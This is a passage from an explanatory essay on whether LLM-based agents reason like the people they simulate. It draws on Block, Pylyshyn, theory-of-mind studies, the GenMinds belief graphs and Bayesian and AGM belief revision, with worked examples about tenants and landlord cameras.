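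Generative agents make the problem worse because they are very good at sounding right. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that plausible role-play does not imply faithful simulation. Developers mostly optimise and evaluate agents for staying in character and justifying themselves sensibly. A simulation also needs the agents' decisions to respond to incentives and constraints as people's decisions do.

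A persona such as "a 58-year-old renter who distrusts her landlord" leaves most of her decision rule unspecified. Many rules fit the description and would produce equally plausible text, and the model may use a stereotype to fill in the rest. The model's behaviour can also change with the wording of the persona or the order of the details, so a researcher comparing two policies may mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the policy.

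Extra training may not solve this. Li and Tao point out that training a model on narratives may improve how an agent describes its motives without making it act on them when incentives change. The cost agent could write movingly about the rent and still oppose the cameras after the landlord had guaranteed it.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses an extreme case to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are sensible, producing an enormous but finite list. To keep the replies consistent, they might write them all as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

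When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it does the same with all three lines so far and types the fourth. It would give sensible replies throughout an hour-long Turing test, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

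Nobody could build this machine. With 10^15 meaningful sentences to choose from and 100 sentences in a conversation, the list would have 10^1500 entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is logically possible. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. If he is right, the machine doesn't behave just like an intelligent person. Even then, the camera agents show that matching answers in one test can come from different reasons.

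Block thought that intelligent beings could work in different ways. He imagined Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but whose minds process information very differently, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Such a Martian could be an excellent colleague but a poor model of how a human tenant decides.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists distinguish between weakly and strongly equivalent models, as Zenon Pylyshyn explains in *What is Cognitive Science?*. A weakly equivalent model reproduces a person's observed outputs for given inputs, while a strongly equivalent model also produces them by the same algorithm, or step-by-step procedure. A calculator and a schoolchild both get 391 for 17 × 23, but the calculator works in binary and uses operations that the child never learned.

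Pylyshyn also describes a sealed box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse normally comes before a single one, but the order is reversed after a certain longer pattern. The box is sending English in Morse code, in which a single pulse is *e*, a double pulse is *i* and the longer pattern is *c*, so the rule is "i before e except after c". An engineer could easily build a copy that follows this rule. If the original box sent French instead, it would stop following the rule, although nothing inside it had changed, while the copy would continue to follow it. An agent fitted to people's survey answers might similarly have learned a pattern that holds only under the conditions in which people gave those answers.

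### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, apply the distinction to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. A person sees an action *A* and infers a mental state *M* by some computation *f*. A model given the same action infers *M′* by its own computation *f′*. Researchers can then ask two questions:

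- Does *M* = *M′*? In other words, do the person and the model give the same answer?
- Does *f* = *f′*? In other words, do they reach it by the same computation?

The same computation starting from the same information will give the same answers, but different computations can also give the same answers. For example, multiplying two numbers gives the same result as looking up their product in a table, though the procedures differ. In mathematics, two functions that agree on every input are the same function, so *f* here has to mean the procedure and not just its results.

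Hu and colleagues illustrate the risk with the mirror test, in which a researcher marks a child's or an animal's forehead with a red dot. A subject that looks in the mirror and touches its own forehead seems to recognise itself. An engineer could make a robot pass by programming it to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot, but this would not show that the robot recognises itself. The test may still be useful for children, because nobody has programmed them with the robot's rule, so it is unlikely to explain what they do.

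### Why verdicts on theory of mind conflict

The two questions help explain a long dispute about whether language models have a theory of mind. A standard test uses stories about false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside, so she should think it contains chocolate. Hu and colleagues recount Michal Kosinski's 2024 report that GPT-4, then a leading model, solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. But when Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, models that had solved the original story still answered that Sam would believe the label.

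Hu and colleagues think the two sides were mostly answering different questions. Success on the standard stories shows that *M* = *M′* for those stories, while researchers use altered stories to look for signs that *f* and *f′* differ. Both sides may be right, because a model can match people's answers on the standard stories without computing them the way people do.

A model that fails an altered story might still keep track of beliefs correctly but overlook that Sam can see through the plastic. People also do worse on altered stories, though not as badly as those models did. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that spelling out such implications resolves many of the models' errors.

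Success by a newer model can be just as hard to interpret. If developers train a model on every story it failed, it may pass the next test without working any differently. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and compare it to adding an entry to a multiplication table after each mistake instead of learning to multiply.

Researchers can also look for *f′* inside the model. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, mainly with the open model Qwen2.5-14B. Its attention heads are the components that draw information from earlier words. The researchers copied the output of one head at a time from one story into another and measured how much the model's answer shifted. Some heads indicated whether a character's belief was out of date, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer.

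Mostly the same heads did this when the question was about an outdated photograph or a copied variable in computer code. The researchers then added the internal signal for "out of date" from the photograph questions while the model answered questions about beliefs. It shifted the answers by 23.2 points on the model's internal scale, compared with 20.9 for the signal from the belief questions.

In people, a brain region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, which many neuroscientists interpret as evidence of machinery specialised for thinking about minds. The model therefore seems to reach the human answer in an at least partly different way. The evidence covers only simple stories, and Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that the model also has some machinery specific to beliefs.

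### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by what it is made of. On this view, the tenant's worry about privacy is the state that news of the cameras causes and that combines with her other beliefs to make her object. That state could exist in neurons or in silicon. Someone might conclude that an agent that behaves like the tenant must share her reasons.

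A functionalist needs to know how an agent works, even when its behaviour matches another's, because functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role. That role includes the state's effects on other internal states as well as on behaviour. Treating matching behaviour as enough confuses functionalism with behaviourism. The concerns of the privacy agent and the cost agent have different causal roles even while both agents give the same answers. David Chalmers makes inner organisation central in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which describes the thesis that the right kind of computational structure is enough for a mind.

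Functionalism answers the objection that software cannot reason as people do because it has no brain, but it also raises the question of how closely two processes have to match. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, consider Pylyshyn's strong equivalence neither attainable nor desirable for AI, because it requires the same algorithm and basic operations. They propose comparing broader features of the process, such as whether a system revises its attempts after failure.

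An agent that simulates a tenant might only need to match her reasoning broadly. It should weigh privacy against her other concerns and respond when one of them changes, but it doesn't have to retrieve memories as a brain does. Establishing even this broad match requires evidence other than matching answers to a single proposal.

### Judging other people by their behaviour

Block accepts that we normally recognise intelligence by behaviour, but he points out that behaviour can mislead. He describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other board. Anyone who watched only one game would think he was a genius. It may therefore be fair to ask for more than matching behaviour from a program, even though we judge other people by what they say and do.

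We seldom suspect people of such tricks because we know they have brains like ours and have learned from similar experiences. We only need their behaviour to help us choose between a few likely explanations. We have no such background knowledge about a language model. Its developers trained it to produce text like people's, so we should expect it to give human-sounding reasons whatever process it uses. Those reasons are therefore weak evidence for any particular process.

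Even people's behaviour often doesn't reveal the reason for it. In another discussion of behaviourism, Block notes that the same movements could be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause. A landlord who wants to know why his tenants object has to ask them, or change something and see how they react.

### Narrowing the candidates with more tests

A researcher can also change the conditions and watch how an agent reacts, and each change may rule out some explanations. A third agent, the agreeable agent, softens whenever the landlord offers anything. It behaves exactly like the privacy agent after the announcement about footage, but if the landlord promises not to raise the rent, only the agreeable agent softens.

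| Probability of opposing the cameras | Privacy agent | Cost agent | Agreeable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proposal | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Footage kept for only two days | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Promise not to raise the rent | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All of this evidence is behavioural, yet it distinguishes three agents that looked identical at first. Psychologists have long worked this way, and Pylyshyn himself argues that they can learn how a mind works without looking inside it.

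One of his examples is an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People memorised a few letters and then pressed a button to show whether a new letter was among them. The answers alone reveal little, since many kinds of memory search would produce correct answers. But each extra letter on the list added roughly the same delay, which suggests that people check the letters one at a time.

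People seem to check the whole list even after finding a match, because each extra letter on the list added the same delay whether or not the target letter was there. If they stopped at the first match, they would check about half the list on average when the target was there and the whole list when it was not, so each extra letter would add twice as much delay when the target was missing. Timing is harder to use with a language model, which does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it produces, however hard the question is.

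Changing the instructions can also overturn a well-established conclusion. When people imagine a map and shift their attention from one place to another, they take longer if the places are farther apart. Many researchers concluded that mental images have spatial dimensions. Pylyshyn asked people to imagine a light going off in one place and on in another, and the effect of distance disappeared. He concluded that people in the earlier experiments had been imagining what it is like to scan a real map, which repeating those experiments would not have revealed.

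Block's machine would pass every such test within its time limit, but a real agent has limited storage. If a real agent responds as people do to many changes that its developers did not anticipate, it cannot simply be looking up the answers, though it could still be using a different process from the one people use. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that research into the procedures people use to think must be combined with research into the brain.

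According to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), differences in behaviour between models and people imply different underlying mechanisms, but similarities do not imply shared ones. Even a difference needs careful interpretation, because Pylyshyn's box behaves differently in French with the same mechanism. An agent that ignores the promise about the rent may reason differently from the tenant, or it may only lack the information that she is short of money.

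The argument survives these replies, but its conclusion is narrower. A behavioural test cannot distinguish between processes that respond alike under every condition it includes. Kim and Boggust accept behavioural fit as the right standard when the only goal is prediction, which does not depend on the process. To claim that the agents reach their answers the way his tenants do, the landlord would also need evidence about the processes inside both.

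## Reasoning fidelity: modelling a person's beliefs as causes that can be revised

The landlord could see why his simulated tenants oppose the cameras if each agent calculated its answer from an explicit record of one tenant's reasons. He could also change one reason and watch the answer change. Li and colleagues propose such agents, called GenMinds, in their position paper. They criticise "demographics in, behavior out" simulations, in which a researcher supplies a persona and collects an answer, but nothing in between represents the person's beliefs.

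They fear that agents will reach false agreement. In their invented example, agents playing rural residents, coastal residents, urban planners and low-income renters discuss compulsory flood insurance. All the agents settle on the same subsidy plan and mention equity and resilience, but none mentions displaced households or lost income from land. They agree because the model is likely to produce moderate text, and none has worked out what the person it represents would lose under the plan.

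### Causal, compositional and revisable

Li and colleagues take three features of human reasoning from cognitive science. Reasoning is *causal*, because people think about what causes what, and even young children test their guesses about causes by changing something. It is *compositional*, because people build new thoughts from parts they already have. For example, someone who has thought about housing density and about public transport can combine the two to judge a plan for flats near a station. It is *revisable*, because people change their assumptions when they learn something new.

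An agent has reasoning fidelity to the extent that it can construct, simulate and revise a structured record of how a belief formed, in a way that mirrors human causal reasoning. Li and colleagues divide this into three measurable properties:

- *Traceability*: a researcher can follow the intermediate steps from the agent's reasons to its position.
- *Counterfactual adaptability*: the agent revises its beliefs predictably when a condition changes.
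- *Motif compositionality*: the agent reuses small patterns of cause and effect, called motifs, in different situations.

A traceable agent for the tenant would show that her mistrust of the landlord adds to her worry about privacy, which adds to her opposition. An adaptable agent would become less opposed if the landlord promised to delete the footage. If he later proposed electronic locks that record when people come and go, an agent with reusable motifs would apply the same worry about privacy to the locks.

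An agent could have all three properties without resembling the tenant. If its record wrongly gave the rent as the reason for her opposition, a researcher could still follow every step, the agent would still adapt predictably when the landlord froze the rent, and it could reuse the pattern for the locks. The three properties describe how well the agent's reasoning is organised. Only the requirement that the record match human reasoning concerns its resemblance to people, and testing that requires data from the people concerned.

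### From an interview to a belief graph

GenMinds starts with a semi-structured interview, which has a planned opening and follow-up questions that depend on the answers. A language model conducts it, asking questions such as "why do you support X?" and "what does Y influence?"

The model then extracts cause-and-effect links from the answers. Each concept becomes a node, and each link becomes an edge pointing from cause to effect. Each edge has a confidence score and a polarity, which indicates whether the cause increases or reduces the effect. A short chain of edges, such as Surveillance → Crime rate → Public safety, is called a motif. Motifs that recur in many interviews form a shared set of beliefs that the model can also draw on when it builds an individual's graph.

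In the next step, the model assembles the motifs into a causal Bayesian network. This is a graph in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point, combined with probabilities that say how each node depends on its direct causes, known as its parents. The probability of any complete set of values is the product of these pieces:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ)

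If the tenant's opposition has three yes-or-no causes, the network needs eight probabilities for it, one for each combination of causes. People don't state these probabilities in interviews, so the program has to estimate them. GenMinds bases its confidence scores on how densely the motifs occur or how much emphasis the person gives them, so a talkative person who repeats herself may seem to hold stronger beliefs than a terse one.

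The same group later built a working interviewer for its benchmark, HugAgent. The graph begins with a single node for the person's position. Li and colleagues add a concept as a candidate when the person mentions it and promote it if she repeats it or sounds confident. Once three important concepts have emerged, the chatbot asks about the connections between them, for example how privacy protection affects support for surveillance. It estimates the probability attached to an edge from node *i* to node *j* with this formula:

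P(*v*ⱼ | *v*ᵢ) = σ(*w*₁*s*_causal + *w*₂*s*_linguistic + *w*₃*s*_motif)

The three scores measure how explicitly the person used causal language, how much confidence the language model assigns to the link, and how well the link fits motifs from earlier interviews. The *w*s are weights, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any total into a number between 0 and 1.

This formula measures how clearly someone asserted a link, not how strong the link is. The tenant may be certain that cameras reduce theft slightly and only suspect that they would make her miserable at home, and the formula would score the link to theft higher. Each edge has a separate number for the strength of the influence, but the formula doesn't use it. The motif score adds a further bias because it is higher for links that other people have already drawn. The neighbour's belief that cameras will raise the rent therefore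 gets a lower motif score, even though an individual graph should preserve unusual reasons like his.

The extraction can also go wrong in simpler ways. In a sample interview about taller apartment buildings, the chatbot turned "negative effect", a phrase from its own questions, into a concept and then asked whether small changes in Negative Effect would change the participant's support. The participant replied that it was called a negative effect because it affected people in a bad way.

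### Observing a condition and setting it

With a finished graph, a researcher can simulate an intervention by setting one node to a chosen value. The notation do(*X* = *x*), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes this from observing that *X* has the value *x*.

Suppose tenants trust half of all landlords. Of the trusted landlords, 80% publish their rules for camera footage, compared with 20% of the distrusted ones. Among tenants, 30% of those with a trusted landlord oppose cameras, compared with 80% of those with a distrusted one, whether or not the landlord publishes rules.

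A researcher who compares buildings will find less opposition where the rules are public, because most of those buildings have trusted landlords:

P(opposed | published) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40

P(opposed | not published) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70

It looks as if publishing the rules reduces opposition by 30 points. But if a law forced every landlord to publish them, half the landlords would still be distrusted:

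P(opposed | do(published)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

Opposition was also 55% before the law, so the law has no effect on it. In the graph, the do-operation removes every arrow into the node it sets, because the law, rather than the landlord's character, now determines whether the rules are public. The program then recalculates the downstream nodes, a step called propagation.

The right calculation for a simulated person is not always obvious. If the landlord voluntarily offers to delete the footage, the tenant may conclude that he is more honest than she thought. If a court orders him to delete it, she learns nothing about his honesty. The do-operation suits the court order but not the voluntary offer, because it removes the arrow from his honesty to his promise, and the agent then cannot infer anything about his honesty from the promise. In HugAgent, Li and colleagues use both ordinary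 updating on evidence and intervention on a causal graph as idealised reference points, and accept that people depart from both.

### Why opposition to surveillance falls by 0.5

Li and colleagues illustrate GenMinds with two answers from an interview about surveillance. One was that surveillance can reduce crime "by aiding investigations with more transparency" and so make the public safer. This becomes the motif Transparency → Crime rate → Public safety. The other was that people worry less about privacy if they know how the data is used, which becomes Privacy ← Transparency → Crime rate.

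They then set do(Transparency = high) to represent a policy such as making cameras more accountable. This lowers the probability of privacy concern from 0.7 to 0.3 and of opposing surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2.

The change in privacy concern cannot explain all of this. Suppose that opposition depended on nothing else, and that its probability was *a* with the concern and *b* without it:

P(opposition) = *a* × P(concern) + *b* × (1 − P(concern))

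When concern falls by 0.4, opposition falls by 0.4 × (*a* − *b*). Because *a* and *b* are probabilities, their difference is at most 1, so opposition could fall by no more than 0.4, from 0.7 to 0.3. To bring it down to 0.2, transparency must also affect opposition through another path, such as the one through crime and public safety. Neither motif contains an arrow into opposition, so the graph must have links that aren't in either motif.

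The paper gives no probability tables, but it is easy to invent one that produces its figures. Assume that transparency is low at first, and that setting it high raises the probability that the person thinks the public is safe from 0.3 to 0.9. The probability of opposition could then be:

| | Thinks the public is safe | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about privacy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Not worried about privacy | 0 | 0.5 |

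Before the intervention, opposition is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.70. Afterwards it is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.20. If only privacy concern had changed, opposition would have fallen only to 0.50, so privacy accounts for 0.2 of the fall and safety for 0.3.

A different table can give the same totals with privacy accounting for only 0.08 and safety for 0.42. If the public later learned that the cameras had not reduced crime, opposition would go back up to 0.50 under the table above and to 0.62 under the alternative. A policymaker would need to know which table is right, but the interview answers do not show which.

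The word "transparency" also seems to have two meanings in the interview. In the answer about crime, it probably means that cameras let investigators see what happened. In the answer about privacy, it means that people know how the data is used. An accountability policy would provide the second kind of transparency, so the arrow from transparency to crime may not apply to it. Without that path or a replacement, opposition cannot fall below 0.3. A careful reader can at least find this confusion in the graph, whereas an ordinary agent could make the same mistake without leaving anything to inspect.

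Li and colleagues present the example to show the method's potential and do not compare its figures with the participant's own reaction to such a policy.

### How RECAP would score an agent

RECAP, the evaluation scheme that accompanies GenMinds, has three inputs. The first is a prompt describing a morally or socially complex situation. The second is a set of real people's answers in which annotators have marked the motifs and chains of belief. The third is a task that requires structured inference, such as reconstructing a person's graph, explaining a position or responding to a hypothetical change.

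Li and colleagues name three metrics but give no formula for any of them. *Motif alignment* is the structural similarity between the person's belief graph and the model's. *Belief coherence* is the internal consistency of the model's reasoning trace. *Counterfactual robustness* is whether the model updates its beliefs sensibly after an intervention.

A formula for motif alignment would be the easiest to write. If the tenant's graph has four edges, the agent's has five and they share three, a standard measure of overlap gives 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 5), or 0.67. But someone would have to decide whether "fear of misuse" counts as the same node as "privacy", and how much to deduct for an edge with the wrong polarity. An agent could also score well by reproducing the edges that nearly everyone draws, so its score would have to be compared with the score the average person's graph would get.

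An agent that scored higher than the tenant on belief coherence would be less like her, and believability ratings have the same problem. So does scoring whether updates are "sensible", if the tenant herself reacts unreasonably. The coherence and update metrics both need a human score as the target rather than the highest possible score.

Li and colleagues' proposal calls for agents to reuse motifs across unrelated topics and to represent the reasoning of different demographic groups, but none of the three metrics measures either. HugAgent's documentation describes scores for matching nodes, edges and motifs, but its published results instead report scores for predicted positions, the weights of reasons, and whether a person thinks one thing increases or reduces another.

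### Three objections and their replies

Li and colleagues answer three objections to their proposal. One is that a simulator has to generalise about groups, because nobody can model every member of a population separately, so some flattening is a useful simplification. They reply that they accept abstraction but object to models that generalise without representing how beliefs and values vary with combinations of age, race, class and experience of institutions. They cite a study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, included "Hey girl!" in its answers when playing a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when playing a white man.

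The reply sets a standard that would be hard to meet with interviews. Six age bands, five racial groups, four classes and three levels of institutional experience make 360 combinations, so a thousand interviews would average fewer than three people per combination. Modelling one person's reasons as a graph avoids stereotyping her, but a simulated city also includes people nobody interviewed. To model them, Li and colleagues plan to estimate which motifs are common in each demographic group. This brings back some of the abstraction they criticise.

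Even a messy set of beliefs has a structure. This is the reply to another objection, that an agent with a tidy structure would be unrealistic because people hold incoherent and even contradictory beliefs. Li and colleagues want "grounded incoherence", in which an agent reproduces how a person came to hold conflicting views and when the conflict persists or resolves. They argue that a language model contradicts itself without any memory or deliberation behind it.

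This is a reasonable aim, but a Bayesian network is an awkward tool for it. The network can represent ambivalence, such as that of a tenant who wants cameras for safety but objects to them for privacy. But its probabilities are always consistent with one another, so it cannot make her favour the cameras when the question mentions burglars and oppose them when it mentions recordings, unless someone adds the wording of the question as another cause.

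The remaining objection is that people also make up reasons after the fact, so an agent that does the same may be behaving authentically. Li and colleagues reply that human rationalisations, however imperfect, rest on a person's memories, values and ideas about causes, while a language model's do not. This is a reason to give an agent beliefs that underlie what it says, but it doesn't show how to find out what a person's beliefs are. If the tenant's explanation in the interview is a rationalisation, GenMinds still builds it into the agent as the cause of her position.

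### An interview records explanations

A belief graph may describe how people explain themselves rather than how they think. Li and colleagues acknowledge in HugAgent that participants may simplify or rationalise, but the interview also prompts people to invent reasons, because a chatbot that keeps asking what causes what will get causes from almost anyone. A tenant who simply dislikes being filmed will come up with reasons when asked, and the graph will show them as the causes of her opinion.

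The quality checks strengthen this effect. Li and colleagues excluded interviews that produced fewer than five concepts, since a sparse graph is hard to interpret. That is sensible for building a dataset, but it favours people who explain themselves at length, so the data cannot be used to estimate how many people have well-developed causal beliefs about surveillance or zoning.

If a landlord only wants to know which arguments his tenants will make at a meeting, a record of how they explain their views is enough, but he may not be able to learn from it what would change their minds.

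### Beliefs that reinforce each other

A Bayesian network cannot represent feedback, because its arrows may not lead back to their starting point. The tenant's mistrust of the landlord makes her suspect that he will misuse the recordings, and the suspicion makes her trust him less. The network can include an arrow for only one of these effects.

A small calculation shows the difference. Let mistrust *m* and suspicion *s* be numbers from 0 to 1 that depend on each other:

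*m* = 0.4 + 0.5*s*

*s* = 0.1 + 0.5*m*

They settle at *m* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.4. If the landlord then makes a promise that removes the 0.1 from the equation for suspicion, mistrust falls to about 0.53 and suspicion to about 0.27. Without the arrow from suspicion to mistrust, suspicion would fall only to 0.3 and mistrust would stay at 0.6. The acyclic version therefore underestimates the promise's effect on suspicion and misses the improvement in trust.

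One remedy is to repeat the nodes over time, so that today's suspicion affects tomorrow's mistrust. This keeps the graph acyclic but requires estimates of how fast each belief changes. Another is the fuzzy cognitive map, a graph with weighted arrows that may form loops. *The Agentic Leash* (2026) describes how a language model can extract one from text. The model lists the nouns, keeps those that stand for something measurable or causally connected, and then assigns weights to the links between pairs. A researcher then runs the map until its values settle, much like the two equations above. One demonstration used a newspaper article by Henry Kissinger and others about ChatGPT, so it shows that a model can map a written argument. Mapping a person's beliefs from an interview would still face the same problems as GenMinds. The map's numbers are also degrees, not probabilities, so it cannot simply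 replace the Bayesian network.

### Belief networks drawn from surveys

A rival approach infers the connections between beliefs from survey answers, without asking people to explain them. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj et al., 2024) used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 controversial statements, on topics from gun control to talking to the dead, on a scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". A statistical method called factor analysis sorted the statements into nine clusters. People's answers tended to correlate within a cluster but not between clusters.

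The researchers then built an agent for each respondent. They gave it the person's demographic details and actual rating of one statement, then asked it to rate other statements. The known rating came from the same cluster as the statement being rated in some runs and from a different cluster in others. The table shows the average distance between the agent's rating and the person's, where ratings run from −3 to 3 with no zero.

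| Model | Demographics only | With a belief from the same cluster | With a belief from another cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 1.60 | 2.16 |

A related belief reduced the error for all four models, while an unrelated one barely changed it or increased it. The models are old and small by current standards, but the comparison is well designed because it shows that the improvement comes from the connection between the beliefs, not just from more information about the person.

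The improvement was modest and varied by model and topic. As an upper limit, Chuang and colleagues measured how well an agent did when told the person's answer to the question itself. Adding a related belief closed between 14% and 40% of the gap between demographics alone and this limit across models. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it closed 61% of the gap on ghosts and other supernatural topics but only 6% on partisan ones. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) also reports that the value of earlier opinions depends on the subject. On data from an online debate platform, demographics were more useful for politics and religion, and earlier opinions were more useful for sports and entertainment.

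These agents have a measured improvement in matching real people, which GenMinds lacks. But the links in their network are correlations across people. Someone who believes in telepathy is more likely to believe in ghosts, perhaps because both beliefs come from the same upbringing. Persuading her that telepathy isn't real might not change her belief in ghosts. The clusters have no arrows to represent which belief causes which, so they provide no basis for a do-operation, and a survey taken once cannot show what happens when one of a person's beliefs changes.

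### Interventions inside simulations

Several later systems make beliefs explicit and then change them or the conditions around them. *POSIM* (2026), a simulation of opinion on social media, gives each agent beliefs in four layers: role, psychology, opinion of the event and level of emotion. The program can save the whole simulation's state and restart it under different policies. The landlord could use this to run the same simulated tenants with and without his promise. Any difference between the two versions that recurred across repeated runs would be due to the promise.

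*ScioMind* (2026) includes a simulation of Australia's social media ban with 43 agents, and draws a causal graph from the program's log of what changed each agent's beliefs. The graph's arrows record events in the simulation, so they avoid the uncertainty of arrows extracted from an interview. They are evidence only about the agents, so someone would still have to compare them with what changes Australians' beliefs.

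*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests whether an explicit belief controls a model's output. The model predicts a moving agent's destination from its path so far and a list of which of 24 places the agent believes are open. When the researchers changed the entry for the agent's destination to "closed", the model reliably gave that destination a lower probability, including for agents it had not encountered before. This matters for GenMinds because an agent might display a belief graph that has no effect on its answers. If editing a belief changes the prediction, that belief does affect the output, but the test does not show that a person would have reacted in the same way.

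The direct test of GenMinds would be to give the same interviews to two agents, one with a belief graph and one without, and compare their predictions with how the interviewed people respond to a change. Li and colleagues designed HugAgent's surveillance questionnaire to test whether a language model combined with a Bayesian network simulates people's answers more faithfully than a model with only a persona. The published results cover ordinary language models and agents with memory or retrieval, but no agent that reasons from a belief graph.

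## What a human-like change of belief looks like

To judge whether an agent has changed its mind as a person would, a researcher needs a standard for comparison. A rational standard is a rule for how anyone should revise a belief after new evidence, while a human standard is a record of how people actually revised theirs. The two often give different answers, even in very simple problems.

### Edwards's bags of chips

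The psychologist Ward Edwards studied the difference with two bags of poker chips. One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that the chips came from the mostly red bag?

Bayes' rule gives the rational answer:

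odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag, and a blue chip 3/7 times as probable, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones:

(7/3)⁸ × (3/7)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6

The odds were even before the draw, so they are now 29.6 to 1, a probability of about 0.97. People typically say 0.7 to 0.8, but 0.7 would be the right answer after drawing a single red chip.

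An agent that answers 0.97 is therefore rational but not human-like. Edwards called people's tendency to change their opinions too little *conservatism*. He noted in *Conservatism in human information processing* that the changes are still orderly and usually proportional to what Bayes' rule requires.

An agent could answer 0.75 just because its model was trained on text about Edwards's problem, so a better test is whether its errors follow the same pattern as people's. Phillips and Edwards found in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966) that conservatism stayed the same when they changed the starting odds or showed more chips, but shrank when each chip was less informative. A human-like agent should therefore come closer to Bayes' rule when the bags are 55/45 than when they are 70/30.

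Experimenters have often found conservatism in tasks like this one, although critics suspect that the artificial set-up exaggerates it. People can also update too much. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which participants saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and judged which cage they came from. Some participants gave too much weight to the starting odds, and others to the sample. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews the evidence on when people update too much and when they update too little.

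Mu and colleagues also found that participants' chances of being right were, on average, over 96% of what they would have been under Bayes' rule. Someone who gives a bag a probability of 0.75 bets on the same bag as someone who gives it 0.97, so a test that records only the choice can miss conservatism.

### Revising beliefs without probabilities

People often just hold a belief or drop it, without attaching a probability. A theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, known as AGM, provides a rational standard for such beliefs. It represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, *K*, that includes everything that follows logically from them, as Hansson (2026) explains in *Logic of Belief Revision*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. There are three ways to change the set:

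- *Expansion*, *K* + *p*, adds the sentence *p* and its consequences, even if they contradict something already in the set.
- *Contraction*, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it. It does not add the claim that *p* is false.
- *Revision*, *K* \* *p*, adds *p* and gives up whatever conflicts with it. This amounts to removing "not *p*" and then adding *p*: *K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

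A revision must follow a set of rules called postulates. The person must end up believing *p* and may not add anything that doesn't follow from *p* and her old beliefs. The result must be consistent unless *p* contradicts itself, and it must not depend on how *p* is worded. These rules rest on the widely held idea that a rational person changes her beliefs no more than the new information requires. *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence* (Schulte, 2002) examines this idea.

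However, more than one change can be minimal. Suppose the tenant believes that her landlord deletes camera footage after two days, and that if he does, nobody can use last month's footage against a tenant. Then a neighbour receives a warning letter with a picture from last month. The tenant must now give up one of these beliefs. In AGM, the choice depends on how firmly she holds each one. If she mistrusts the landlord, she could rationally give up the first and conclude that he isn't deleting the footage, and if she trusts him, she could rationally give up the second and conclude that someone copied the footage first.

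Logicians also disagree about some of the postulates, and Hansson names *recovery* as one of the most debated. It requires that someone who drops a belief and later regains it also regains everything else she believed before. Suppose the tenant reads in a leaflet that the landlord owns a building in Leeds, and so believes that he owns a second building. She discovers that the leaflet is a hoax and drops both beliefs. If she later learns from a reliable source that he does own a second building, recovery would require her to believe again that it is in Leeds, though she has no reason to.

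Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that AGM describes rational revision, so people who break its rules count as irrational under the theory. An agent's following the rules therefore does not show that it revises beliefs as people do.

### Order, withdrawn evidence and good news

The order in which people receive evidence often affects what they come to believe. Under Bayes' rule it makes no difference, because multiplying the same likelihood ratios in any order gives the same result. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes a 1946 experiment in which Solomon Asch gave participants a list of words about a person, ordered either from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse. The earlier words shaped their impressions more, which is called a primacy effect.

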